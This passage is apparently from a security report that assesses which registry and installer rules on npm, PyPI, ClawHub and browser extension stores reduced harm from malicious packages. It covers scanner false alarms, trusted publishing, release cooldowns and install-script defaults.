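ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious in May, or 38 percent of the total. The label means users should look more closely before trusting a skill, but a warning on more than a third of the registry is easy to ignore. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored warnings from automated tools.

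Some warnings identified a real problem in a skill that wasn't malicious. For example, one of OpenClaw's own maintainers had published a Roku TV controller that ClawScan rated suspicious. Its description didn't make clear that it could also take commands through Telegram, and it had no clear control over who could send them. The maintainer apparently meant no harm, but users would still want to know about these problems.

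Other warnings were wrong. In the month before its post of about 30 April, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills had been wrongly auto-flagged as suspicious. At about 15 a day, these appeals took up much of the moderators' attention. The two-thirds share isn't the scanner's error rate, because it leaves out correct warnings that nobody disputed and wrong ones whose authors never appealed.

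A false alarm can cost an honest publisher users and hours spent working out what triggered it. If ClawHub goes further and wrongly treats the skill as malicious, it can hide the listing and may keep the publisher's future releases hidden until someone reviews the case. A banned publisher also loses the tokens needed to publish automatically.

False alarms can also encourage publishers to make their skills harder to inspect. In March, the developer iret77 disputed a flag that marked a skill called Clawsy as suspicious. The developer believed that installation scripts in earlier versions had caused the flag, and had moved them out of the package. The new version contained only documents, which told users to download a script from GitHub and run it immediately.

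The scripts may have been legitimate, as iret77 said. But ClawHub could no longer scan them as part of the package, and the developer could change them at any time without publishing a new version. In trying to satisfy the scanner, the developer had adopted the same installation method as ClawHavoc.

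## Which publishing rules reduced harm at npm and PyPI?

npm and PyPI receive malicious packages all the time, as ClawHub does, but their most serious attacks have come through packages that people already trusted. A JavaScript program often depends on hundreds of packages by people its author has never met, so one bad release of a small component can reach thousands of companies within hours.

npm and PyPI have both tightened the rules on who can publish a release and how. Each rule made a particular kind of attack harder, but attackers often found another way in. The registries have mostly measured how many people adopted the rules, not how much harm the rules prevented. The clearest measurements are of how quickly malware is removed, and quick removal limits an attack that has already started.

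### How attackers got into trusted packages

In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package he no longer used, gave control of it to a stranger who had offered to help. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes the attacker as posing as a harmless contributor to an unmaintained project. The attacker then added a component designed to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. Because the maintainer had given them permission to publish, they didn't need to steal a password.

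ua-parser-js, which websites use to identify a visitor's browser, had an active maintainer. In October 2021 someone took over his npm account and published three versions that mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords.

Ultralytics, an image-recognition package on PyPI, used GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically by following scripts called workflows. In December 2024, attackers compromised the project's workflows and then the API token it used for publishing (PyPI, 2024). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of five registries, reports that the attackers released two malicious versions through the project's own workflow and uploaded another two with a token that nobody had revoked.

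npm had two large attacks in September 2025. A phishing email led the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small packages that much JavaScript software relies on, to a fake npm site. He entered his password and a one-time code there, and the attackers used them to publish versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. About a week later came Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. It searched infected computers for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their owners' packages. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* reports that it reached hundreds of packages.

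### Two-factor login

Two-factor login makes a stolen password much less useful because the registry also checks a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. npm began requiring it in 2022 for the maintainers of its most popular packages. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required it of everyone who publishes. The rule is meant to prevent account thefts like the one at ua-parser-js.

Starting with popular packages made sense. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found in a simulation that training and vetting about 140 influential npm maintainers would halve the number of unvetted maintainers whom an average package implicitly trusts. The simulation did not measure the effect on attacks.

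Two-factor login also protects maintainers who have lost control of their email. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, found 2,818 npm maintainers, together owning 8,494 packages, whose email addresses used expired domains. Anyone who bought such a domain could receive the maintainer's mail and reset the npm password, unless the account had two-factor login.

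PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reported in August that over 140,000 users had set up a second factor. That was about a sixth of PyPI's 850,000 accounts, but about 80 percent of the people who had logged in that year were using one. Users without one couldn't publish until they enrolled. PyPI concluded that requiring a second factor had "drastically reduced" the risk of malicious code arriving through a stolen account. This is plausible, but PyPI didn't give the number of takeovers before and after the requirement, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

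The chalk and debug attack succeeded despite two-factor login, because a fake site can pass a one-time code to the real site before the code expires. A hardware security key prevents this. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook explains that the browser ties the key's response to the real site's address, so a response made on a fake site doesn't work.

Both registries have been moving people towards such keys. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52 percent of its active users had a second factor that resists phishing. PyPI users who still use codes must also confirm logins from new devices by email. GitHub, which owns npm, planned after Shai-Hulud to phase out one-time codes there, according to Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security*.

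Even a hardware key offers limited protection once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer. In March 2026 attackers spent about two weeks preparing an attack on Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a popular package for fetching data over the web. Saayman's account, quoted in Solar Designer's *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), describes someone impersonating a company founder, a convincing workspace on the chat service Slack and a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. During the meeting Saayman saw a notice that some software was out of date, and he installed what he thought was the missing program, which gave the attackers remote access.

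Attackers published two malicious versions of axios on 31 March and used the maintainer's account to delete users' reports of the problem. The first version was online for just under three hours.

In June 2026, GitHub began making important npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This delay might have helped in the axios attack, because Santos-Grueiro found that the attacker had changed the account's email address. But an attacker who knows about the delay can leave the address unchanged.

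### Trusted publishing and short-lived tokens

A project that publishes automatically traditionally keeps a token in its build system. The token may work for months or years, and an attacker who gets it can publish without logging in. Trusted publishing removes the need to store a token. The maintainer tells the registry which code repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service proves the workflow's identity to the registry, which issues a token that soon expires.

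PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. npm followed in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025), so it wasn't yet common there when Shai-Hulud began stealing tokens two months later.

Trusted publishing is meant to prevent attacks like the one on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the Trivy compromise exposed an API token. On 24 March the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. They did the same to Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, three days later. Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

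Projects that still need stored tokens can at least make them expire. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new publishing tokens would last seven days by default, down from 30, and at most 90 days, where previously there was no limit. Expiry protects against someone finding an old token in a forgotten file, but does little against a worm that uses each token as soon as it finds one. The LiteLLM attackers published within five days of the Trivy compromise, so a seven-day token might still have worked.

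The registries also revoke leaked tokens. npm's *Protecting Package Publishers* describes an early version of this practice, in which GitHub reported any npm token found in public code and npm revoked it. PyPI revoked tokens that Shai-Hulud had exposed and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The revocations may have prevented attacks, or the attackers may have had no interest in PyPI.

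By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects, about 7 percent of the total, used trusted publishing. More than 20 percent of the files uploaded that year were published this way. These figures don't measure how many attacks trusted publishing prevented.

Adopting trusted publishing doesn't necessarily disable older ways to publish. The axios maintainers already used it, but Datadog Security Labs found that the attacker bypassed the build system by publishing directly from the stolen account. Ultralytics had left an old token active. npm now lets a project refuse tokens altogether, and Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reported that GitHub planned to make this the default.

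To estimate how much refusing tokens would help, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases. Refusing tokens would have stopped 20 of the releases, but not the other 21, which came from stolen accounts. This is the best available estimate, but it covers only a selection of well-documented attacks, and attackers might have switched methods if tokens hadn't worked.

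Trusted publishing can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported one in October that exposed more than 1,500 npm packages with 10 million downloads.

### Signed records of origin

A signed record of origin, also called provenance or an attestation, identifies the repository and workflow that produced a release. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) dates these records to 2023 on npm and 2024 on PyPI. npm now creates one automatically when a project uses trusted publishing. If an attacker uploads a release with a stolen token, the record will normally be missing, which could warn users.

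The record identifies where a package came from but not what it contains, so it can't expose an attacker who has taken over the build system.

That happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that every maintainer had two-factor login and that the project used trusted publishing, so there was no long-lived token to steal. According to GitLab, the attacker still got in by proposing a code change that a badly configured workflow ran. The attacker's code then planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that more privileged workflows also used. This let the attacker read the temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory.

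Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). CybelAngel calls these the first documented malicious npm packages with valid records of origin.

In June GitHub changed both settings the attacker had relied on. By default, a standard step in GitHub's workflows no longer fetches an outsider's code in the situations attackers most often exploit, and less trusted workflows can't alter the shared cache.

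The ChainDrop worm got around these changes in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package with around 127 million downloads a week. They added malicious files directly to the main copy of the code and immediately made a release, which the build system published with a valid record. The worm then used stolen tokens to spread. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages.

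Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a later case in which ten malicious versions of a single package all had valid records. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with a valid record.

Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses this weakness more directly. The build system can upload a release, but a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before it becomes public. Someone who controls only the build system or the GitHub account therefore can't publish a release. The protection works only if maintainers turn it on and notice when they didn't start a release.

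Records of a release's origin help users only if their software checks them. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that this rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never had any records, so there was nothing to compare. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the check by adding evidence of their own.

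The setting also blocks some legitimate releases. It blocked installation of the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer of the semver package had published by hand.

Most packages still have no records. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found records for 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages in each of four registries, including npm and PyPI. Records are more common for popular packages, where they matter most. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of npm packages with regular releases, 51 percent of the popular packages had records, compared with 26 percent of those picked at random.

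### Quarantine and look-alike names

Before August 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a suspicious project except delete it, which was almost impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how an administrator can instead hide a project from installation tools and stop its owner from changing it, then restore it if the report turns out to be wrong. By the end of 2024 administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code, and corrected this after administrators got in touch.

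PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time, so reports could sit unread overnight or at weekends. The next step was to quarantine a project automatically when enough credible people reported it. One proposal required two reports, at least one from a trusted researcher.

An automatic quarantine of this kind stopped the malicious Telnyx releases in March 2026, while people dealt with LiteLLM.

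| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Total time available | 2 hours 32 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The automatic response was slower, perhaps because the system had to wait for enough reports. LiteLLM is very widely used, and 13 people reported it, but the malicious versions still had more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine. Automated builds probably inflate that figure.

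PyPI has better figures on removal than on prevention. In the year to August 2024, administrators resolved over 90 percent of issues within 24 hours. In 2025 they handled 66 percent of malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within 24, and the slowest took four days. The 24-hour figure barely changed, so most of the improvement probably came earlier. PyPI's charts for 2024 show that the time malware stayed online fell from days or months to hours or minutes, but they leave out nights and weekends.

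Response times are also measured from the first report, and some malware goes unreported for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Popular packages have more people watching them, and the releases in Santos-Grueiro's 12 attacks stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. This is why some installers can now wait a day or more before accepting a new version.

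Look-alike names, which the ClawHavoc attackers also used, are a different problem because the attacker creates a new package instead of hijacking an existing one. In 2025, PyPI began automatically flagging suspicious names when someone creates a project. PyPI hasn't reported how many malicious packages this caught or how many legitimate ones it flagged.

Such a check wouldn't have directly prevented any of the hijackings, since the attackers used the real packages, but it might have disrupted the axios attack. The malicious versions of axios installed "plain-crypto-js", a name similar to that of the well-known package crypto-js. The attacker had put it on npm about 18 hours earlier.

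### Did the rules reduce harm?

The main evidence of an overall effect comes from ReversingLabs, a security company whose figures Expert Insights reported. The company detected substantially less malware on PyPI in 2025, while malicious open-source packages rose 73 percent overall. It attributes the PyPI decline to compulsory two-factor login and trusted publishing.

The timing fits, but the explanation is doubtful. PyPI says most of its malware arrives in newly created projects. Trusted publishing can't stop those, because the attacker owns the project. Two-factor login makes it slower to create throwaway accounts, which may have discouraged some attackers. Others may have preferred npm, or PyPI's faster removals may have deterred them.

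As on ClawHub, a few accounts can publish a large share of the malicious packages. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reported that the software company Sonatype found 454,600 new malicious packages that year, most of them on npm. A single account published more than 150,000 malicious packages within days. If Sonatype counted those, blocking that account would have cut the total by about a third without protecting many users.

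Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 established, hijacked packages in npm's malware advisories between April 2023 and September 2026. Only 119, under 3 percent, came through the project's own trusted publisher. That share is low, but npm didn't offer trusted publishing for most of the period. A fair test would compare how often attackers hijack similar packages with and without trusted publishing, and the registries' announcements contain no such comparison.

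The individual attacks are more informative because in most of them it is clear which rule was missing or how the attacker got around an existing one.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | Most relevant rule | Why it didn't stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | The maintainer handed over the project | None of these | The attacker had permission to publish |
| ua-parser-js, 2021 | Stolen account | Two-factor login | npm didn't yet require it |
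| Ultralytics, 2024 | Subverted build, then an old token | Refusing tokens | It would have stopped only the second pair of releases |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Phishing | Hardware keys | The maintainer used one-time codes |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen tokens | Trusted publishing, with tokens refused | npm had introduced it only two months earlier |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen token | Trusted publishing, with tokens refused | The project adopted trusted publishing afterwards |
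| axios, 2026 | Control of the maintainer's computer | Delay after account changes | npm introduced it in June |
| TanStack, 2026 | Subverted build | Staged publishing | It was new and optional |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Stolen GitHub account, then stolen tokens | Staged publishing | It was optional |

The rules seem to have made the simplest attacks harder. A password alone is no longer enough to publish on PyPI, and a worm can't steal publishing tokens from a project that doesn't allow them. But the attackers who hijacked axios and TanStack still succeeded, though it took them more effort. Quarantine is the only one of these measures that could have shortened every attack in the table, because it works regardless of how the attacker got in.

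### The cost to volunteers

Many maintainers work unpaid, and these rules add to their work. Socket collected reactions to the plan GitHub announced after Shai-Hulud. Wesley Todd, a JavaScript developer, welcomed stricter logins but objected that projects unable to use trusted publishing would have to create a new token by hand every week. The plan also included no way to use a second factor in automated releases. Another developer said that Electron, a framework for building desktop apps, had more than 50 packages to move to trusted publishing, although the team had already intended to do this.

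GitHub dealt with some of these complaints. At first, npm's trusted publishing worked only with GitHub's and GitLab's build services. GitHub added CircleCI in April 2026. Staged publishing then let maintainers approve an automated release with a second factor. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* offered example projects for maintainers to copy. A small project that uses an unsupported build service still has to renew its tokens or publish by hand.

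Stricter logins also create work for the registries, since people lose phones and recovery codes. PyPI's staff resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025, though not all of these would have involved a second factor.

Before introducing one recent rule, PyPI measured how many projects it would affect. Until July 2026, a project could add files to a release that was years old, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to a version that users had long trusted. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the idea of closing old releases had stalled because some projects added files to them when a new version of Python came out. PyPI's staff checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Developers at a packaging summit broadly agreed that those projects could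 publish a new version instead. PyPI then introduced the 14-day limit, although it knew of no attacks that had used this method.

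## Which installation defaults protected package users?

Registries can't catch every malicious release before someone downloads it, so users' safety depends heavily on what the installer does on their computers. npm is both the JavaScript registry and the program most people use to install packages from it. For years, the npm installer accepted releases as soon as they appeared and let them run commands immediately. pnpm, a rival installer, has changed both defaults. By late 2026, the npm installer had stopped letting releases run commands automatically but still accepted brand-new ones.

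### Code that runs during installation

Some packages include an install script, which runs commands during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's type of computer. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes how npm traditionally downloaded a package and everything it depended on, then ran all their install scripts with the user's full permissions. A malicious script could therefore copy someone's passwords before they had opened the program.

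Python has a similar weakness. If a package comes as source code, pip, Python's standard installer, builds it by running the publisher's code, traditionally a file called setup.py. PyPI also hosts ready-built packages called wheels, which pip unpacks without running anything from them. Users can set pip to install only wheels, but some packages don't offer one.

In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan and colleagues found install scripts in 2.2 percent of 1.49 million npm packages (33,249), but in 93.9 percent of 3,635 known malicious packages (3,412). The researchers could read the malicious commands in 485 cases. The commands sent the user's data to an outside server in 344 of these cases, and downloaded and ran a harmful tool in 115.

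The 93.9 percent may be too high for malware in general, because scanners can easily check install scripts and the sample contains only malware that someone had caught. The data also date from 2021, and newer counts are scarce. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* still used the 2.2 percent figure in 2026. Suiche's *Supply-Chain Attacks Cluster*, an analysis written by an AI agent, counted 549 npm advisories about install scripts that steal credentials and 17 PyPI advisories about setup files that contact the network, but neither number is a share of all malicious packages.

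Even with that uncertainty, blocking install scripts seems worthwhile, since it would stop a lot of malware and leave about 98 percent of packages unaffected. The share of projects affected would be higher than 2 percent, though, because an average npm package relies on 79 others. If install scripts were spread evenly, one or two of those would have one.

### From automatic scripts to approved ones

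pnpm stopped running dependencies' install scripts in version 10, released in January 2025. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that users now list the packages whose scripts may run, and that installation fails if any other dependency has one. Bun, another installer, also blocks dependencies' scripts by default, as the forum user postalcoder noted, and makes exceptions for a list of trusted packages.

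npm followed with version 12 in July 2026. Robert, a blogger, called this the first break with the old behaviour in sixteen years. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), dependencies' install scripts no longer run unless the project has approved them. npm also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. A Git dependency could previously bring its own settings file and use it to run a program of the attacker's choice, even for users who had turned scripts off.

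Version 12 also stopped npm from automatically compiling packages that contain a file called binding.gyp, a behavior attackers had just started to exploit. Earlier versions compiled these packages even if they listed no install script. In early June, a worm called Miasma used such files to run its code, which, Socket pointed out, got it past scanners that only read the list of scripts. Pinggy's *npm v12 install scripts disabled* reports that the worm compromised 57 packages in under two hours.

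npm's new default broke some legitimate software, and the cause can be hard to spot. pnpm stops when it meets an unapproved script, but npm skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* warns that image processing or a database connection may fail later, possibly only once a website goes live. Pinggy's list of packages that commonly break includes sharp, which resizes images, and sqlite3, a database. Developers can fix this by approving the scripts they trust, and npm saves their choices in a project file that colleagues share. An optional setting makes npm stop with an error instead of skipping unapproved scripts.

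pnpm warns that attackers might hijack a package whose scripts the user has already approved, and the malicious script would then run. Approval lists work best against newly introduced scripts. In the axios attack, the script came with a newly added dependency, so npm 12 would have skipped it.

It is too early to see the effect of npm 12's new default in attack statistics. The security company StepSecurity counted 56 attacks on trusted packages and similar components in the 12 months to August 2026, 50 of them since February. npm 12 came out only a few weeks before that period ended, and anyone still using an older version has the old default.

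### Locking versions

Projects usually accept a range of versions for each dependency, such as any LiteLLM release from 1.80 up to but not including 2. By default, the installer picks the newest version in the range, which an attacker may have published a minute ago. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, so later installations fetch the same ones. A malicious release is then installed only when someone updates the lockfile or starts a project without one.

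Such updates are frequent, and software often starts them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2 percent of update schedules for Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, were daily. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes how an AI coding agent decided to update a project's lockfile during the LiteLLM attack. The update downloaded the malware and ran it.

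A lockfile can also cause users to install a bad package version, for instance if a colleague created the file during an attack. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has checked every lockfile entry against the user's own rules before downloading anything.

### How release delays work

A release delay, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore versions younger than a chosen age. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) gives the example of two newer versions of LiteLLM, a safe one released three weeks ago and a malicious one released yesterday. A seven-day delay makes the installer choose the safe version instead of the malicious one it would otherwise take.

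Delays on adopting new releases began as a way to avoid broken software. Renovate, another update tool, introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, which could break projects that had already adopted it. Most of the other tools added delays in 2025 and 2026 because of malicious releases. daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists each tool's settings, some of which have since changed.

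| Tool | Default delay in late 2026 | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | One day, since version 11 in April 2026 | Any length, in minutes |
| npm | None | Optional since February 2026, in days |
| uv, a Python installer | None | Optional, written as a phrase such as "7 days" |
| Dependabot | Three days, since July 2026 | Any length, in days; security updates skip the delay |

pnpm's default is weaker than it appears. If no version is old enough, pnpm installs the new one anyway, adds it to a list of exceptions and prints a message. A look-alike package that an attacker created an hour ago has no older version, so the default presumably lets it in. Users who set a delay themselves, even the same one day, get a strict version that asks first or, in an automated build, stops.

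The settings are also easy to get wrong. Bun and pnpm give the setting the same name, but Bun's value is in seconds and pnpm's is in minutes. Someone who copied pnpm's value for a one-week delay, 10,080, into Bun would get a delay of 2.8 hours.

Few people turned delays on when they had to do it themselves. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, from July 2025, when the delay option became available, to the end of April 2026. Of these projects, 135 (about 9 percent) adopted it. Among 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. The most common delay was seven days, which made up 64.3 percent of the general delays still in place at the end of the study period.

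### How many attacks would a delay have avoided?

William Woodruff argued for delays in a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) helped to publicise in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the attacker had less than a week before someone stopped the attack. A 14-day delay would have prevented nine of the ten.

Dreizler's June 2026 list also has ten attacks, about half of them more recent than Woodruff's post. A delay works if the registry removes the malicious version before it reaches the required age, so the times in the list can be compared directly with delays of one, three and seven days.

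| Attack | Time available | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | 30 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 40 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | 2 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| axios, 2026 | 3 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Nx, a build tool, 2025 | 4 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| tj-actions, a component for GitHub's build service, 2025 | 1 day | Borderline | Avoided | Avoided |
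| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 1 day | Borderline | Avoided | Avoided |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | 3 days | No | Borderline | Avoided |
| xz, a compression tool, 2024 | 5 weeks | No | No | No |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | 4 months | No | No | No |
| Share avoided | | 50 to 70 percent | 70 to 80 percent | 80 percent |

Some of the times are approximate. According to PyPI's timeline, LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for over two and a half hours, but this doesn't change the result. The tj-actions entry is less certain because the attackers pointed existing version labels to new code, so a tool that checked the label's age would have accepted it. If tj-actions counts as a failure, the share for seven days falls to 70 percent. No installer setting could have helped with polyfill.io, a website that served code directly to other sites.

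Santos-Grueiro has more precise data on the 41 malicious releases from stolen tokens and accounts. None is known to have stayed online for more than 2.5 days. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, or 88 percent. A delay of three or seven days would have kept out 40, and it is unknown how long the remaining release stayed online.

By contrast, daniakash found that a seven-day delay would have blocked only 11 of 21 well-known incidents. But five of the 21, including the SolarWinds break-in and the accidental Log4Shell flaw, weren't malicious releases on a package registry. Without those five, the delay would have blocked 11 of 16, or 69 percent.

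These lists consist mostly of famous attacks on popular packages. A delay is much less useful against obscure malware that goes unreported for years. Tassio (2026) used a broader source, GitHub's security advisory database combined with download figures, and recommended an eight-day delay.

For hijacked popular packages, most of a cooldown's benefit comes from the first day. GitHub says in *The case for a cooldown* that it chose three days to outlast most of these attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. Santos-Grueiro's figures support that choice, since the releases with a known removal time were all removed within three days.

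### Would anyone notice if everybody waited?

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a delay works only because other people install the new release first and get hacked, and that if everyone waited, nobody would raise the alarm. insanitybit (2025) adds in *on dependency cooldowns* that Woodruff's results come from conditions in which most targets update quickly, and that attackers might behave differently if targets updated slowly.

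Automated scanners weaken this objection considerably. Companies such as Socket, Snyk and Aikido look for malicious releases without waiting for users to install them. Heffner reports that Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication, almost three hours before its removal. Because these companies sell early warnings, they would still have a commercial reason to keep looking if all users waited.

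But scanners don't find everything. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* acknowledges that its own scanner, GuardDog, and similar tools depend on having a rule for what the attacker does. The infection that GitGuardian investigated was discovered because a computer was under unusual load, and the xz backdoor because a system was running slower than expected. Both discoveries required somebody to run the malicious code.

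If everyone waited a week, scanners would probably still catch the crude attacks within hours, but subtle ones might go undetected until people started installing them. In practice, people won't all wait equally long, since npm users still have no delay by default and others' delays range from a day to a week or more. Paterson would prefer the registry to hold every new release in a queue before offering it to anyone, which would protect users who never change a setting.

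### What waiting costs when a fix is urgent

Delaying the installation of new package versions holds back security fixes as well as malware. According to Heffner, attackers exploit a large share of the flaws on CISA's list on the day they become public. A user who waits a week to install a fix could be exposed for the whole week.

Dependabot avoids much of the delay to security fixes because its waiting period doesn't apply to security updates. pnpm users can exempt a particular package or version from the waiting period. Both approaches require someone to recognise that the release is a security fix, so a fix that a maintainer publishes without an advisory is delayed like any other update.

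As insanitybit points out, an attacker could also exploit the exemption by publishing a malicious version and then reporting a flaw in the previous one, so that people rush to update. A participant in the online discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* replied that a maintainer has to approve a GitHub advisory. That requirement stops an attacker who has only a publishing token, but not one who has taken over the maintainer's GitHub account.

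### What gets past these defaults

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code in the program itself, which runs when someone uses it. The malicious code in chalk and debug, for example, ran inside any web page that loaded the packages, so it didn't need an install script. insanitybit's notes on Woodruff's ten attacks list two more that worked this way, on web3.js and num2words. This is a much larger share than Zahan and colleagues' figures suggest, perhaps because code hidden in a popular program will run on many computers anyway.

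A release delay can still stop this kind of attack if someone finds the code before the delay ends, but it fails against patient attackers. The malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for about two months, and the person behind the xz backdoor had spent two years earning the project's trust. A delay also doesn't reliably stop sabotage by a package's real owner. In 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc added code that wiped files on Russian computers, and that code remained available for weeks.

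insanitybit would rather limit what packages can reach. An installer has little reason to read arbitrary files or contact arbitrary servers, and most programs need only a few network connections once they are running. Under this proposal, a package would declare the access it needs, as browser extensions do, and the user would have to agree again whenever an update asked for more.

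## Which rules reduced harm from browser extensions?

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, such as ad blocking or grammar checking. They already declare the access they need, as insanitybit would like packages to do. Since 2009, Google (Chrome) and Mozilla (Firefox) have limited what extensions can access, where people can install them from and what code they can run. The evidence is strongest for the limits on where people can install extensions, although it comes from Google's own counts of complaints. Malicious extensions still get into the official stores, and some reach millions of people.

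### From full access to declared permissions

Early Firefox extensions had the same powers as the person using the browser. They could read or change files and start other programs, much as an OpenClaw agent can by default. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Saxena and Boodman, 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 22 did not need all of this access. However, 19 relied on unnecessarily powerful features, which made it hard to take the access away.

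Barth and colleagues proposed a different extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome. They assumed that most developers were honest but wrote buggy code that a malicious website could exploit. Each Chrome extension therefore comes with a manifest, a file listing the browser features and websites the extension can use. If an extension doesn't have permission to read bookmarks, an attacker who takes it over can't read them either.

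Chrome also splits an extension into parts. Content scripts work on web pages but have few powers, while the core has all the extension's permissions but doesn't interact with pages directly. Chrome also separates content scripts from a page's own code, using a barrier called isolated worlds. A content script and the page's code can both change the page and see each other's changes, but they can't exchange references to objects in each other's code (Boodman, 2010, *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*).

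Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well Chrome's design limited the harm from flaws in extensions. They reviewed 100 extensions by hand, the 50 most popular and 50 picked at random, and built attacks to confirm what they found. They found 70 flaws in 40 of the extensions.

Isolated worlds worked well, since only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts. The split between content scripts and the core was less reliable. Carlini and colleagues examined what an attacker could do if they took over the content scripts of 61 other extensions. In 23 of these extensions, the attacker could have used some or all of the core's powers, because the developer had let the content script request them.

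Flaws in the core were more serious, and 27 extensions had them. In 12 of these, an attacker could have read and changed any website the user visited. Permissions limited the damage in the other 15, including four extensions that had no permissions to exploit.

Developers often ignored optional precautions. Carlini and colleagues found flaws in 31 extensions that two simple habits would have prevented, such as using encrypted connections where available. They calculated that banning two unsafe practices would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. One of the bans would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions, but their developers could have repaired them all without major changes. Google later made some of these restrictions compulsory, partly because of the study.

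None of this stops a malicious developer. A translation extension has to read the pages it translates, and a developer who wants to steal data can request the same permission. Google and Mozilla needed other rules to address that.

### Ending installs from outside the store

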